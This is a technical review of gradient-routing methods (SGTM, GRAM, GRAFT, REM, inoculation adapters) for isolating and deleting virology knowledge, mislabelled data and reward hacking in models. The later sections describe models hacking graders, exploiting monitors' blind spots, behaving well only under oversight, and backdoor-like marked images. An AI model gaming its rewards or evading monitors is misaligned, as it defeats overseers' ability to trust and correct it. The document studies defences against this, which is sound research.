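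The published results cover only the version with every module deleted. They show that much of the skill went into the modules, but not that virology went into the virology module. This distinction matters to a developer who wants to remove virology and keep cybersecurity, because all four modules had trained on the unlabelled virology data. Roland and colleagues say that unrelated modules learned far less than the relevant one, but results from deleting all the modules together can't establish that.

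The GRAM paper offers absorption as the explanation for GRAM's lead but does not test it directly. The three main papers on gradient routing in language models share authors: Cloud worked on all three, Goldman-Wetzler on the first two and Anil on the last two. Their results agree across different models and data, but a replication by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence than another paper by these authors. The evidence for absorption in reinforcement learning is weaker so far.

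### Wrong labels

The experiments with Spanish and with GRAM removed labels, which is a milder problem than mislabelling. In SGTM, a retain label switches off the dedicated weights in the forward pass. If a virology paper is labelled retain by mistake, the shared weights have to predict its text without the dedicated weights, so absorption can't happen and the method offers no more protection than filtering. GRAM has nearly the same problem, because text labelled as general activates at most one module, picked at random.

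Shilov and colleagues designed SGTM to allow for mislabelling. Only text the classifier is confident about should get a forget or retain label, and doubtful text should go into the unlabelled group. In their bilingual tests, the retain group contained only English, and the labels that GRAM kept were all correct. A classifier that is confidently wrong could do more harm than these results suggest. The Wikipedia experiment includes some errors of this kind, since a random tenth of the non-biology articles got retain labels regardless of any biology they contained.

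When harmless text carries a forget label by mistake, isolation lets trusted users keep the knowledge, whereas filtering withholds it from everyone. Absorption should limit how much other users lose, because the dedicated weights have little to learn from text that the shared weights already predict well. But the shared weights still miss the training they would have received from the mislabelled text.

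In the bilingual setting, Shilov and colleagues varied the share of Spanish that the classifier caught and the share of English that it wrongly flagged. SGTM had a higher loss on English than filtering across most of the range, but the gap shrank as the classifier got worse. SGTM was clearly better at removing Spanish over most of the range, and its lead was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. When the classifier caught every Spanish story, the two methods removed Spanish equally well.

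The shrinking disadvantage on English may partly reflect differences in training time. Each model made one pass through the data it was allowed to use, so a model whose filter wrongly discarded a lot of English also trained for less time. A developer would probably replace the discarded text with other text, which would make filtering look better.

The results suggest that filtering is better if the classifier can catch practically all the unwanted text without discarding too much harmless text. The hazardous-biology classifier described earlier shows how hard that is. If catching the last few per cent means discarding a lot of harmless text, SGTM lets the developer use a less aggressive classifier threshold and leave the doubtful text unlabelled.

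### Errors with a pattern

In the controlled tests, labels were hidden at random, so the unlabelled Spanish stories were just like the labelled ones. Real classifiers, however, tend to miss particular kinds of text. One trained on research papers might catch most virology journals but overlook laboratory protocols or forum posts.

Judging by the two-weight model, it could matter a lot whether the missed examples resemble the labelled ones. Suppose that missed examples activate the dedicated weight at only half strength, because it learned from a different kind of text. The output is then a + b on a labelled example and a + ½b on an unlabelled one, where a is the shared weight and b is the dedicated one. Both outputs should be 1, which is possible only if a = 1 and b = 0. Given enough training, the shared weight therefore learns the whole skill, as it does under filtering, but more slowly.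 With 20% of the examples unlabelled, a averages about 0.62 after 100 examples, compared with 0.88 under filtering and 0.17 when the missed examples resemble the labelled ones.

Some evidence suggests that absorption extends beyond the kind of text that is labelled. When Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology words, the loss also stayed higher on other words in virology papers. The Wikipedia labels also missed biology systematically, mostly in articles on other subjects. Both cases are fairly favourable because the labelled and unlabelled text had much in common. Roland and colleagues list label errors that depend on the data as an open question.

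Labels can also be hardest to get where they matter most. Cloud and colleagues point out that people may find it harder to label difficult tasks, and that a model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to behave differently where oversight is missing. A monitor that can't detect a particular behaviour would then miss it every time.

### Wrong training targets

If an example's training target is wrong, not just its routing label, the developer will want no version of the model to keep what the network learned from it. The best evidence on this comes from image classifiers, where a wrong target is a wrong category.

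*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) introduced example-tied dropout, a method that doesn't need a list of the wrong labels. Each image activates its own small, fixed set of extra neurons during training, and the developer switches off all the extra neurons afterwards. The later memorization sinks work in much the same way, but with passages instead of images.

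In the test, 10% of the training images had randomly chosen wrong labels. The table shows how often the network reproduced its training labels before and after the extra neurons were switched off, and its accuracy on new images.

| Images | Wrong labels reproduced | Correct labels reproduced | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
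| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The network had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, then forgot almost all of them. An ordinary sparse network of comparable size still reproduced 99.8% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10, so the reduction in size does not explain the forgetting. The network also forgot some correct labels, but most of the images affected were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset.

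This works because random errors have nothing in common. If one photograph of a frog is labelled "truck", no other image reinforces that error, and training on the other frogs pushes the shared neurons the other way. Maini and colleagues measured this opposition. While the network was memorising the wrong labels, the average gradients of the mislabelled and correctly labelled examples mostly had a cosine below −0.75 in every layer. The conflicts between tasks in multi-task learning were usually far weaker.

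Errors that follow a pattern behave differently from random ones. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of error: random wrong labels, labels swapped between two categories, and images with a small added mark that all carried the same wrong label. An attacker could use the third kind to make a classifier misidentify any marked image. Example-tied dropout worked on random errors but failed on the marked images, because the shared neurons learn the link between the mark and the label as a general rule. *FairDropout* (2025) nevertheless applies example-tied dropout to spurious correlations, which are also patterns that many examples share.

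Patterned errors can also make retraining on filtered data fail. A random error that the filter misses affects little beyond its own image, but a few missed images with the mark are enough to teach the network the whole rule. Hazardous skills are more like the second case, since virology papers contain related information and a network can generalise from the ones a filter misses.

REM starts from a model already trained on the errors, and it uses whatever errors the developer has found since. It has four steps.

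1. Add new neurons to every layer.
2. Train the old weights to stop producing the known wrong answers, using the unlearning method NPO. This also damages the model's general ability.
3. Repair the damage by training on all the data, including the errors. Each image uses all the old neurons and a random set of the new ones, except that the known errors all share one set. The old weights continue to unlearn the known errors at the same time.
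4. Delete the new neurons.

The network is meant to learn the error in the shared set in step 3, so that it learns undiscovered errors of the same kind there too. This is similar to absorption, but it starts after training, when the old weights may already hold the error. Step 2 is necessary because the network would otherwise keep using what it had already learned.

Schoepf and colleagues put 1,000 errors into CIFAR-10 and varied the share that the developer had found, from 10% to 100%. The table gives averages over the three kinds of error and ten discovery rates.

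| Method | Corrupted images classified correctly | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the known errors | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Example-tied dropout alone | 57.0% | 88.0% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

When half of the marked images were found, the share of marked images that got the attacker's label fell from 99% to about 10% within five rounds of training. With the new neurons still in place, the model kept giving the wrong label, so the error had moved into those neurons, which the developer deletes.

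On average, most of REM's improvement over NPO seems to come from alternating between unlearning and repair, while moving the error to new neurons adds a few points. Schoepf and colleagues multiplied the two accuracies into a single score, which averaged 73.4 for REM and 56.4 for NPO alone. When they kept the repeated unlearning but replaced the redirection with ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data, the score was still 69.8.

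## Costs to training and to the skills one keeps

Expand, Route, Ablate weakens the skills a developer wants to keep, and routing more data does more damage. When Cloud and colleagues identified more of the stories they wanted the model to forget, they routed more data, and the ablated model therefore became worse at everything else.

A short repair after ablation undoes much of the immediate damage. For the small story model, the researchers trained on 64 random retain stories and kept the weights from the step with the lowest loss, usually within the first two steps. The 0.7-billion-parameter model needed more training, on about 0.03% as much text as the original training used. Deleting its virology region raised perplexity on general web text from 18.6 to about 130. Perplexity then fell to 19.2 after the repair and the brief virology retraining described earlier.

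The method is sensitive to its settings. A developer who has to repeat a full training run to find good ones loses some of the saving from training only one model.

### The compute penalty of SGTM

Shilov and colleagues measured the cost of SGTM in training computation. They trained ordinary models of 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and fitted a curve to their losses:

loss = α × C^(−β)

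Here C is the computation used in training, and α and β are constants, fitted separately for biology, neighbouring subjects and general knowledge. Solving for C gives the computation an ordinary model would need to reach SGTM's loss.

For general knowledge, the penalty was 5% or 6%. The paper gives both figures, even in the appendix that calculates them, and doesn't explain the difference. The penalty measures lost learning, since the masks take very little arithmetic. About 4% of the tokens had forget labels and never updated the shared weights, which could account for much of the penalty.

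The gap between SGTM and filtering is wider. On general knowledge, the two filtered models matched an ordinary model trained with 10% and 15% more computation. They trained for as many steps as the others, with other articles replacing the ones removed. SGTM was about 14% behind the model filtered only for biology. Filtering would have a smaller advantage if the developer had no useful text to replace what the filter removed.

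### The version that keeps the skill

These figures describe SGTM after ablation has removed its biology knowledge. In the standard set-up, that is the only useful model the run produced. The full model, meant for trusted users, predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation.

The partly unmasked version described earlier gave a better full model, with penalties of 30% on biology and 3% on neighbouring subjects. Its general knowledge was slightly better than the ordinary model's. But this version kept more biology knowledge after ablation, so a developer has to choose between a better model for trusted users and more thorough removal for everyone else.

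This problem is much smaller in GRAM, which has a compute ratio of 0.98 for virology when the virology module is on. Its modules have more capacity relative to what they must learn. Each has about 6% as many weights as the ordinary model and covers a skill that makes up 0.25% of the text, whereas SGTM reserved less than 2% of its weights for about 4% of the text. GRAM also lets some skill text update the shared weights, but that is probably not the main reason for the difference, because the kept topics still had a ratio of 0.88 when Roland and colleagues blocked all such updates in the story experiment.

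### Small domains and small adapters

DEMix works less well when one domain is much smaller than the rest, because every expert has to learn basic language from its own domain. This is feasible with eight large datasets but hard with one story topic out of 48. In Roland and colleagues' test, the expert for stories about deadlines produced the text "time was running out, and time was" in one sample.

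Roland and colleagues attribute DEMix's poor scores to this imbalance and the lack of a permanent core. That explanation fits the small topics better than the general stories, where DEMix also did badly even though its general expert had the other 44 topics to learn from. Something else in the setup may have lowered its scores, so the test is weak evidence about how DEMix would do with experts sized to fit their domains.

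An adapter on a frozen base doesn't have to relearn basic language. Roland and colleagues warn, based on earlier work, that its capacity is limited, but their own experiments don't show this limit. They gave each adapter as many weights as a GRAM module, or a rank of about 128 in the 800-million-parameter model. The virology adapter reached a ratio of about 0.95, close to the GRAM module's.

### One training run instead of five

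Both GRAM and LoRA produce all five combinations of skills in the main comparison with the same amount of computation as one ordinary training run. The table compares the 800-million-parameter models with one ordinary model.

| Method | Training computation | Weights to store |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 5 | 5 |
| One base, with a fully fine-tuned copy per skill | 1 | 5 |
| LoRA on a frozen base | 1 | about 1.25 |
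| GRAM | 1 | about 1.25 |

The fivefold saving in training is relative to training models from scratch on filtered data. Fine-tuning a full copy of a clean base for each skill saves just as much, but the developer then has to store and run five models. GRAM's four modules add about 197 million weights in total, and a version with one skill uses a quarter of them.

GRAM uses the same amount of training computation as the ordinary model because Roland and colleagues shortened its run to make up for the extra weights. They estimated computation as the number of tokens multiplied by the number of active weights. At their settings, a module is active on roughly 23% of batches, so by this estimate GRAM trains on only about 1.4% fewer tokens than the ordinary model.

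The developer also has to choose GRAM's two probabilities: p_as, for updates to the shared weights, and p_cr, for random modules on general text. LoRA has one comparable setting, the ratio of general to skill text during adapter training. The table shows how the compute ratios for children's stories changed as Roland and colleagues raised each setting from its lowest value to its highest.

| Setting raised | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
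|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, p_as | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 1.04 | 0.69 → 0.89 |
| GRAM, p_cr | 0.98 → 0.79* | 1.05 → 0.92 | 0.77 → 0.71 |
| LoRA, general-to-skill ratio | 0.82 → 0.90 | 1.06 → 0.90 | between 0.69 and 0.74 throughout |

*With every module off.

Raising p_cr makes the modules less specialised, so performance on the kept topics gets worse. Roland and colleagues recommend 0.3 to 0.5 for p_as and 0.2 to 0.5 for p_cr. LoRA's setting mostly trades general ability for performance on the kept skill and has little effect on how well the unwanted skill is removed.

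The experiments used learning rates and batch sizes tuned on ordinary models for GRAM and LoRA as well, apart from some adjustments during fine-tuning. In multi-task learning, undertuned baselines had made gradient surgery look better than it was, but here any mismatch in these two settings would more likely make the isolation methods look worse.

Large training runs add an engineering problem, because GRAM's modules learned less when all the small batches in an update followed the same routing decision. In the 200-million-parameter check, this procedure also lowered the ordinary model's ratio for kept skills from 1.00 to 0.76. About two-thirds of GRAM's drop, from 1.11 to 0.75, therefore seems to come from filling each update with one kind of text rather than from masking. The comparison used only one run of each kind.

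Mixing the text requires more complicated code. For each small batch, the program must run the protected modules normally but treat their weights as constants in the backward pass, so that their gradients stay separate. Roland and colleagues expect that using GRAM in a commercial model would take significant effort, and that developers may prefer to avoid the complexity.

### Switching on several modules

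Four removable skills give 16 possible combinations. Filtering would need 16 training runs to cover them all, while a modular model needs only one, as long as its modules work together.

GRAM's modules worked together, unlike the LoRA adapters described earlier. GRAM scored about the same on virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, although training had never activated all four at once.

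Roland and colleagues don't know what causes this difference. Both methods mixed general text into the training of their modules, so this practice alone can't explain it. The difference may arise because GRAM's shared weights keep adjusting to the modules during training, whereas LoRA's base is frozen before the adapters exist. Switching on several modules in the low-rank version of GRAM, and in the frozen base with feedforward modules, would show whether the type of module or the training procedure matters.

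### Adam and masked gradients

The simple update rule at the start moves each weight in proportion to its current gradient, so a gradient of zero means no movement. Most large models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep two running averages for every weight. Leaving out some small corrections, the rule for a gradient g is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

new weight = old weight − η × m / √v

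The average m, called momentum, smooths the direction of the updates. The average v tracks the size of the gradients. Dividing by the square root of v makes the steps similar in size for weights with large and small gradients.

This division cancels any constant scaling. If a developer doubles all of a weight's gradients throughout training, both m and √v double, so the steps stay almost exactly the same. Doubling the gradients of only some examples gives those examples more influence relative to the others but doesn't make the weight move faster overall.

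Momentum causes a different problem, because it keeps a weight moving after a mask sets its gradient to zero. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the values in both the SGTM and GRAM experiments, a weight whose gradient has been steady takes a first masked step 92% as large as its last ordinary one. If the mask stays on, the weight moves about as far as it would in 12 more ordinary steps before it stops. This movement isn't leakage from the masked examples, since m contains only gradients from examples that the weight could learn from.

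A module whose skill is rare gets long runs of zero gradients, which also shrink v. When a nonzero gradient arrives, AdamW divides it by a very small number. With the same two values, that single gradient moves the weight about six times as far in total as it would in a steady stream of gradients. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even weights that have learned nothing new.

GRAM's separate optimizers solve these problems when a whole update excludes a group of weights, because skipping the group leaves its weights and both of their averages unchanged. Roland and colleagues credit this solution to Shilov and colleagues, whose paper describes setting gradients to zero before the optimizer step but doesn't mention separate optimizers.

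Skipping doesn't help when a single update mixes masked and unmasked examples, because the unmasked ones still update the weights. GRAFT, the two-adapter method in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, has such mixed updates. When a monitor flags an answer, GRAFT masks the kept adapter's gradients and doubles the other adapter's. The doubling is meant to preserve the total pressure towards the flagged behaviour. Without it, the monitor would weaken that behaviour during training and act as an indirect reward signal.

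Suppose half of the answers in every batch are flagged, and every answer gives both adapters the same gradient g. The table shows the size of each step in multiples of the learning rate. It excludes the separate anchor training that GRAFT gives the kept adapter.

| Training method | Adapter to keep | Adapter to delete |
|---|---|---|
| No masking or doubling | 1 | 1 |
| Masking and doubling, ordinary Adam | 1 | 1 |
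| Masking and doubling, GRAFT's optimizer | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Masking halves the kept adapter's average gradient to 0.5g, and doubling raises the other adapter's to 1.5g. Ordinary Adam divides each by its own size, so both steps return to 1. GRAFT calculates m from the altered gradients but v from the gradients before masking and doubling. It therefore divides both by g, so the steps keep their intended sizes of 0.5 and 1.5 and add up to 2, as they did without masking.

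Flagged answers still affect the kept adapter slightly under this scheme, because their gradients contribute to v. They can change how far a weight moves but not the direction. The program also has to store both the original and the altered version of each gradient. That takes little memory for a pair of adapters, but doing the same for all the shared weights in pretraining would require a second full set of gradients.

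## Isolating unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A model usually learns reward hacking from its own answers, whereas it learns virology from text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average scores more likely. If a shortcut scores well, the model uses it more often, and the next batch of training data contains more examples of it. During training, a monitor checks each trajectory, the full record of one attempt, and provides the routing labels.

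A monitor's mistakes can do more harm than a text classifier's. Suppose a model gives 16 answers to one problem. Ten fail, two solve it honestly, three use a hack that the monitor catches, and one uses a hack that it misses. Every answer that passes the tests gets a reward of 1, so the average is 6/16, or about 0.38, and the undetected hack is 0.62 above it. If the developer subtracts 2 points from each flagged answer, the average falls to 0 and the undetected hack is 1 point above it. If the developer drops the flagged answers instead, the average is 3/13, or about 0.23, and the undetected hack is 0.77 above it. Honest solutions get the same boost, but only two of the 12 honest attempts succeeded, while the undetected hack may work every time. If the monitor always misses the same kind of hack, training can make that kind steadily more common.

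The developer also wants to remove something different. A model that can program well enough to be useful can also work out how to cheat on a programming test. In cases like this, Cloud and colleagues suggest isolating the model's tendency to do something, such as cheat, and leaving the ability alone. They expect tendencies to be easier to isolate than abilities, but deleting the part of the network responsible for a tendency carries another risk. The rest of the network has to act in situations that the deleted part used to handle, and further training to repair it could change its tendencies again.

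### A grid game with partial oversight

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an agent in a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The developer wanted the agent to go to the diamond. An episode ended when the agent reached either object, or after 32 steps. In most episodes, the training program could detect only that the agent had reached one of the two. In the small share of episodes under oversight, it could also detect which one. The agent's input showed which squares were under oversight, so the agent could learn to behave well only there.

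This experiment used the hybrid agent from earlier, which had a diamond expert, a ghost expert and a gate between them. The agent earned the same reward for reaching either square. After an overseen episode, an extra loss trained the gate to favour the expert that the masks had allowed to learn. Episodes without oversight updated the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers fixed the gate so that only the diamond expert was active.

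With 5% oversight, the routed agent did about as well as agents trained with penalties or filtering did with 30%. The penalised agent avoided ghosts only under oversight, and the filtered agent never learned the best route when oversight was below 40%. The masks and the gate were both necessary. With masks alone, the experts began to specialise but the effect faded on average, and the gate alone didn't separate them reliably. The routed agent had learned to go to diamonds but not to avoid ghosts, so it still walked into a ghost that lay on its shortest path.

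Researchers who later reran the code found that early stopping, a standard precaution, removed most of the routed agent's advantage over the penalised one. The penalised agent's true score rose early in training, then fell as the agent learned to exploit the episodes without oversight. The researchers set aside some of the labelled episodes, trained on the others, and kept the version of the agent that scored best on the set-aside episodes. With labels for 1% of episodes, the penalised agent came close to the routed one but remained slightly behind.

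This objection is fair for the grid game, where the original comparison trained every agent for a fixed number of steps. But early stopping needs labelled episodes that are representative of unsupervised ones. If the held-out episodes looked supervised to the agent, an agent that behaved well only under supervision would pass the check. A developer whose monitor always misses one kind of hack has no labelled examples of that kind to hold out.

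### Random errors and blind spots

Penalizing reward hacking can work well even when the monitor that detects it is inaccurate. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the function used to grade its answers. With no intervention, the trained model hacked about 79% of the time. Penalties based on perfect labels reduced this to about zero. When the monitor's verdicts were wrong at random 10% of the time, the model learned the hack in one of three runs, and the hacking rate averaged 15% across the runs. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet penalties based on it prevented hacking in every run.

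A language model used as a judge was right only about half the time, but it caught roughly 85–95% of the hacks, so penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection. The judge also flagged many honest answers, and the trained model became worse at programming.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports the opposite for monitors of the same two types. Models penalised by a probe or a language-model judge consistently learned to hack, and learned to answer in ways that lowered the monitor's accuracy. Simulated monitors with lower overall accuracy but uncorrelated errors worked better. This makes sense because a monitor with random errors will probably catch a hack it missed the first time, while a monitor with a blind spot will miss the same hack every time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor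 will work during training.

### How GRAFT trains two adapters

GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), the two-adapter method from the last section, uses the monitor to decide which weights learn from an answer and does not change the answer's reward. Ward, Hu and colleagues published it in October 2026 in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They freeze a trained model and add two small feedforward networks of equal size to every layer. One network in each layer belongs to the adapter to keep, and the other to the adapter to delete.

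1. The model answers each problem several times with both adapters on. A program scores the answers, and the monitor flags some of them.
2. The training program compares each score with the average score of the unflagged answers to the same problem.
3. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the adapter to delete, with doubled gradients.
4. The model also answers problems from an *anchor environment*, a set of similar tasks without loopholes. Only the kept adapter is on for these, and only that adapter learns from them.

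After the last step, the developer deletes the second adapter. Anchor training trains the kept adapter to work without the second one, which is also the purpose of switching off the dedicated weights on retain data in SGTM. GRAFT's modified optimizer keeps Adam from cancelling the masking and doubling.

The averaging rule in the second step matters because flagged answers tend to have high scores. In the example with 16 answers, the average score is 0.38. Subtracting that from each of the 13 unflagged answers' scores gives a total of −1.9, so the kept adapter would mostly learn what not to do. Subtracting the unflagged answers' own average, 0.23, gives a total of zero.

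In that first batch, the kept adapter learns from the same answers as it would under filtering, including those that use the undetected hack. The methods diverge later because filtering never reinforces the hack that the monitor catches, whereas under GRAFT the adapter that will be deleted learns that hack and the model keeps using it during training.

Ward and colleagues also tried low-rank adapters, which separated the behaviours less well. Their explanation is that two low-rank adapters add their corrections to the same matrix, just as a and b add to the same output in the two-weight model. If each correction could be any matrix, an unflagged answer would give both adapters the same gradient, and they would learn the same things. Feedforward adapters have their own hidden neurons, so their updates can differ. Roland and colleagues found little difference between the two types of adapter,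 but their modules mostly trained on different data.

### Qwen3-8B and the hacks its monitor missed

The main experiment used a number puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model returned a solution and the code to test it, and earned full reward if the solution passed that test. It could hack the reward by making the test always pass, by removing the check on the puzzle's rules, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every case of the first hack and none of the other two. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on data that included some hacks, so it started with a hack rate of 4.7%.

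Penalties eliminated the hack that the monitor could catch, but the model learned to remove the rules check in about 26% of its answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who could see only the reward and the monitor's flags would have ranked this model above the other baselines, although it cheated about 28% of the time overall.

With GRAFT, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of its answers before deletion. After deletion, the total hack rate averaged 1.6%, lower than at the start of training. The kinds of hack that the monitor missed never became common during training. On a version of the puzzle where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was 16 or 19 percentage points higher than at the start (the paper gives both figures).

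To measure the effect of routing, the researchers let every answer update both adapters and then deleted one. This model solved about as many puzzles but still hacked in about 22% of its answers. Anchor training, which used ordinary programming problems, made no significant difference here. A model trained only on those problems didn't learn to hack but improved only slightly at the puzzle.

*Inoculation prompting* was a stronger competing method. The developer adds an instruction to cheat during training and removes it afterwards, hoping the model will then cheat only when told to. It did worse than GRAFT in the main experiment, but equally well when only half of the problems could be hacked. In that version, every method solved the puzzle itself about equally well, presumably because the model could always practise honest solutions on the other half.

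The deleted adapter had learned more than one way of cheating. On a hackable set of programming problems, the full model cheated about 40% of the time, mostly by writing in the expected answers, which wasn't possible in the puzzle. The starting model cheated 11.5% of the time, and deleting the adapter brought the full model's rate down to about 10%. But the effect depended on how closely the prompts resembled those used in training. In four of five less similar formats, the full model cheated about as often as the starting model, and the only effect of deleting the adapter was to make it 3 to 7 points worse at the tasks.

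### Six small environments and weaker monitors

The researchers also trained a 135-million-parameter model in six toy environments. In one, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is, and earns a small bonus for using any of four emphatic words, three of which the monitor recognises. With penalties, the model learned to use the fourth word every time. Across the six environments, penalties and filtering nearly eliminated the hacks that the monitor could catch but left high rates of those it could not. GRAFT had the lowest overall hack rate and still improved on the starting model at the intended tasks.

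Penalties contributed to GRAFT's results in these tests. The researchers couldn't find suitable anchor tasks, so they trained the kept adapter alone in the same environments and penalised flagged answers, which made up a fifth of all answers. Without the penalties, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two environments and below the starting model's level in a third. A separate test used prompts that couldn't be hacked as anchors, with no penalties. The hack rate after deletion was zero, even when only one answer in 17 came from these prompts. This supports the claim about hacking, although the anchor prompts may have produced some of the improvement on the intended tasks.

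Next, the researchers lowered the probability that the monitor flagged a hack it could normally recognise to 50%, 25% or 10%, while keeping its blind spot. GRAFT led to less hacking than penalties at every level, and even at 10% it often led to much less than training without intervention. But it was also often worse at the intended task, so the choice depends on how much task performance a developer is willing to give up to avoid hidden hacking.

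The monitor's ability to recognise hacks matters more than these averages suggest. In an addition task with emphatic words, the researchers swapped the words that the monitor caught with the ones it missed, and the model trained with GRAFT then hacked about 60% of the time. The same swap did little harm in two other environments, which they attribute to the monitor still catching a substantial share of the hacks. Because they designed all six environments so that penalties would fail, the results show that GRAFT can help when a model exploits a monitor, but not how often that happens in ordinary training.

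### Fine-tuning on other models' hacks

Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples removes the feedback loop, because what the model learns doesn't change what it trains on next. Ward and colleagues tested this case by training Qwen3-32B on records of other AI models carrying out long programming tasks. Half of the records contained reward hacking. The researchers labelled a random 20% of those, which left hacks in about 44% of the unlabelled records. The labelled hacks updated only the adapter that would be deleted, and the unlabelled records updated both adapters, except for a random 1% that served as anchors.

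The evaluation used 99 new tasks with known weaknesses in the grading. When a prompt explicitly told the models to cheat, the GRAFT model never did. The untrained model cheated on about 30% of the tasks, as did a model fine-tuned on perfectly filtered data. A model trained with two adapters but no routing cheated on about 80% after one adapter was deleted. The GRAFT model also solved as many tasks honestly as the one trained on filtered data.

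After GRAFT, the model ignored instructions to cheat, whereas the filtered model still followed them. This is odd, because the two models should have behaved similarly if GRAFT had only prevented the kept adapter from learning the hacks. One possibility, which the researchers did not test, is the kind of compensation that left a at −1 in the two-weight model. The kept adapter may have learned from honest examples to counteract the other adapter's hacking, and it would continue to do so after that adapter was deleted. The researchers point out that ignoring instructions isn't always desirable, since a developer might legitimately ask a model to look for flaws in a test.

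Without that prompt, the results are much less clear. Nearly every method led to hacking on fewer than about 5% of tasks, including the two adapters without routing, which also solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. The two exceptions, with higher rates, were training on everything and removing just the labelled hacks. With one training run per method and only 99 tasks, the experiment can't rank the others. So GRAFT made this model very resistant to instructions to cheat, but the test doesn't show that routing is needed to keep cheating rare in ordinary use.

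### Inoculation adapters

The developer can also isolate the bad behaviour structurally, by training an adapter on it alone, freezing the adapter, and leaving it switched on while the rest of the model trains on the full data. This method requires no decision about where each example's gradient should go. Deleting the adapter afterwards should remove the behaviour. In the two-weight model, b is already 1 before a starts to train, so a bad example leaves no error for a to learn from.

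This idea predates GRAFT. In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) called such adapters "security vectors". They trained one on 100 harmful conversations, then fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 other harmful conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of the most harmful answers from 0% to 55% across three tests. With the adapter on during training and off afterwards, the share stayed at 0%. When the researchers mixed harmful conversations with questions about invented people, the model trained with the adapter learned the new facts as well as it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

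The protection weakened when the learning rate for fine-tuning was five times the rate used to train the adapter. Training a new adapter at the higher rate restored the protection. Zhou and colleagues think the original adapter had not adjusted to such large changes in the surrounding weights. This is a general weakness of frozen adapters, because the rest of the model keeps changing during fine-tuning.

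Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested whether a model could learn one trait from its training data without learning another that always accompanied it. In one experiment, every training answer was in French written in a cipher, and the researchers wanted the model to learn only the French. They first trained an adapter to use the cipher, froze it, and trained a second adapter on the encoded French. When they removed the first adapter, the model answered in ordinary French and could not reliably use the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencoded French. Inoculation prompting failed here because a prompt can't bring out an ability the model doesn't yet have.

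Across nine such experiments, the plain version strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but also weakened the wanted one. Two versions with trainable gates kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. A frozen adapter with random weights had almost no effect, so the first adapter must already have learned the unwanted trait. Its training text didn't have to resemble the later data, so a developer can use examples of a bad habit from elsewhere. On average, these adapters did better than inoculation prompting and three other methods, but Riché and colleagues caution that the uncertainty is too wide to say by how much.

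They also searched for prompts that might accidentally bring the unwanted trait back. After inoculation prompting, the trait returned with prompts that shared a few words with the training instruction, or even reversed its meaning. The plain adapters created no new triggers in three experiments, while the version with the most gates created several weaker ones.

The experiments in both papers used fixed training examples, so they don't show what happens when a model with a frozen bad adapter generates its own training examples. Such a model might explore little except the bad behaviour. GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter in Ward and colleagues' test with Qwen3-32B, but that comparison also rests on a single run of each method.

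### Three explanations for GRAFT

The kept adapter learns from every undetected hack, so something must limit the number of these hacks or how much the adapter learns from each one. Ward and colleagues suggest three mechanisms.

- *Less exploration.* Once the model regularly earns full reward with a hack that the monitor catches, an undetected hack earns no more, so training has little tendency to make it common.
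- *Inoculation.* The adapter to delete may make undetected hacks more likely too. The model then already gives them a high probability, and each one produces a smaller update.
- *Absorption.* The adapter to delete may already contain features useful for hacking, so a larger share of each update goes to it.

Cloud and colleagues used "absorption" to mean the last two together. Only inoculation occurs in the two-weight model, because a and b always get the same gradient from an unlabelled example.

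Reduced exploration is consistent with the Qwen3-8B results, where the undetected kinds of hack never became common. It can't explain the fine-tuning results, because the training examples were fixed. Nor can it explain the results in the toy environments where the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training. GRAFT's lead over the frozen adapter suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter isn't the full explanation either.

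The evidence for absorption in the narrow sense is weak. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish stories mostly updated the dedicated weights. When Ward and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in toy environments, the size of the gradients did not clearly separate the two adapters. They describe these experiments as exploratory and don't report the details, so the results don't confirm absorption but aren't strong evidence against it either. The set-ups also differ, since Shilov and colleagues trained a whole network from scratch and GRAFT adds small adapters to a frozen one.

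### How GRAFT fails

GRAFT doesn't discourage hacking during training, which can stop the model from learning the intended task. In one version of a sorting task, the model couldn't easily tell which prompts rewarded a hack, so it tried the hack on all of them. As a result, it produced no correctly sorted lists for training to reinforce. Penalties worked slightly better because they made the model try other answers.

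Training on honest answers updates both adapters, so deleting one may also remove part of what the model learned about the task. And deleting it won't remove the hacks that the monitor misses if they have too little in common with the ones it catches.

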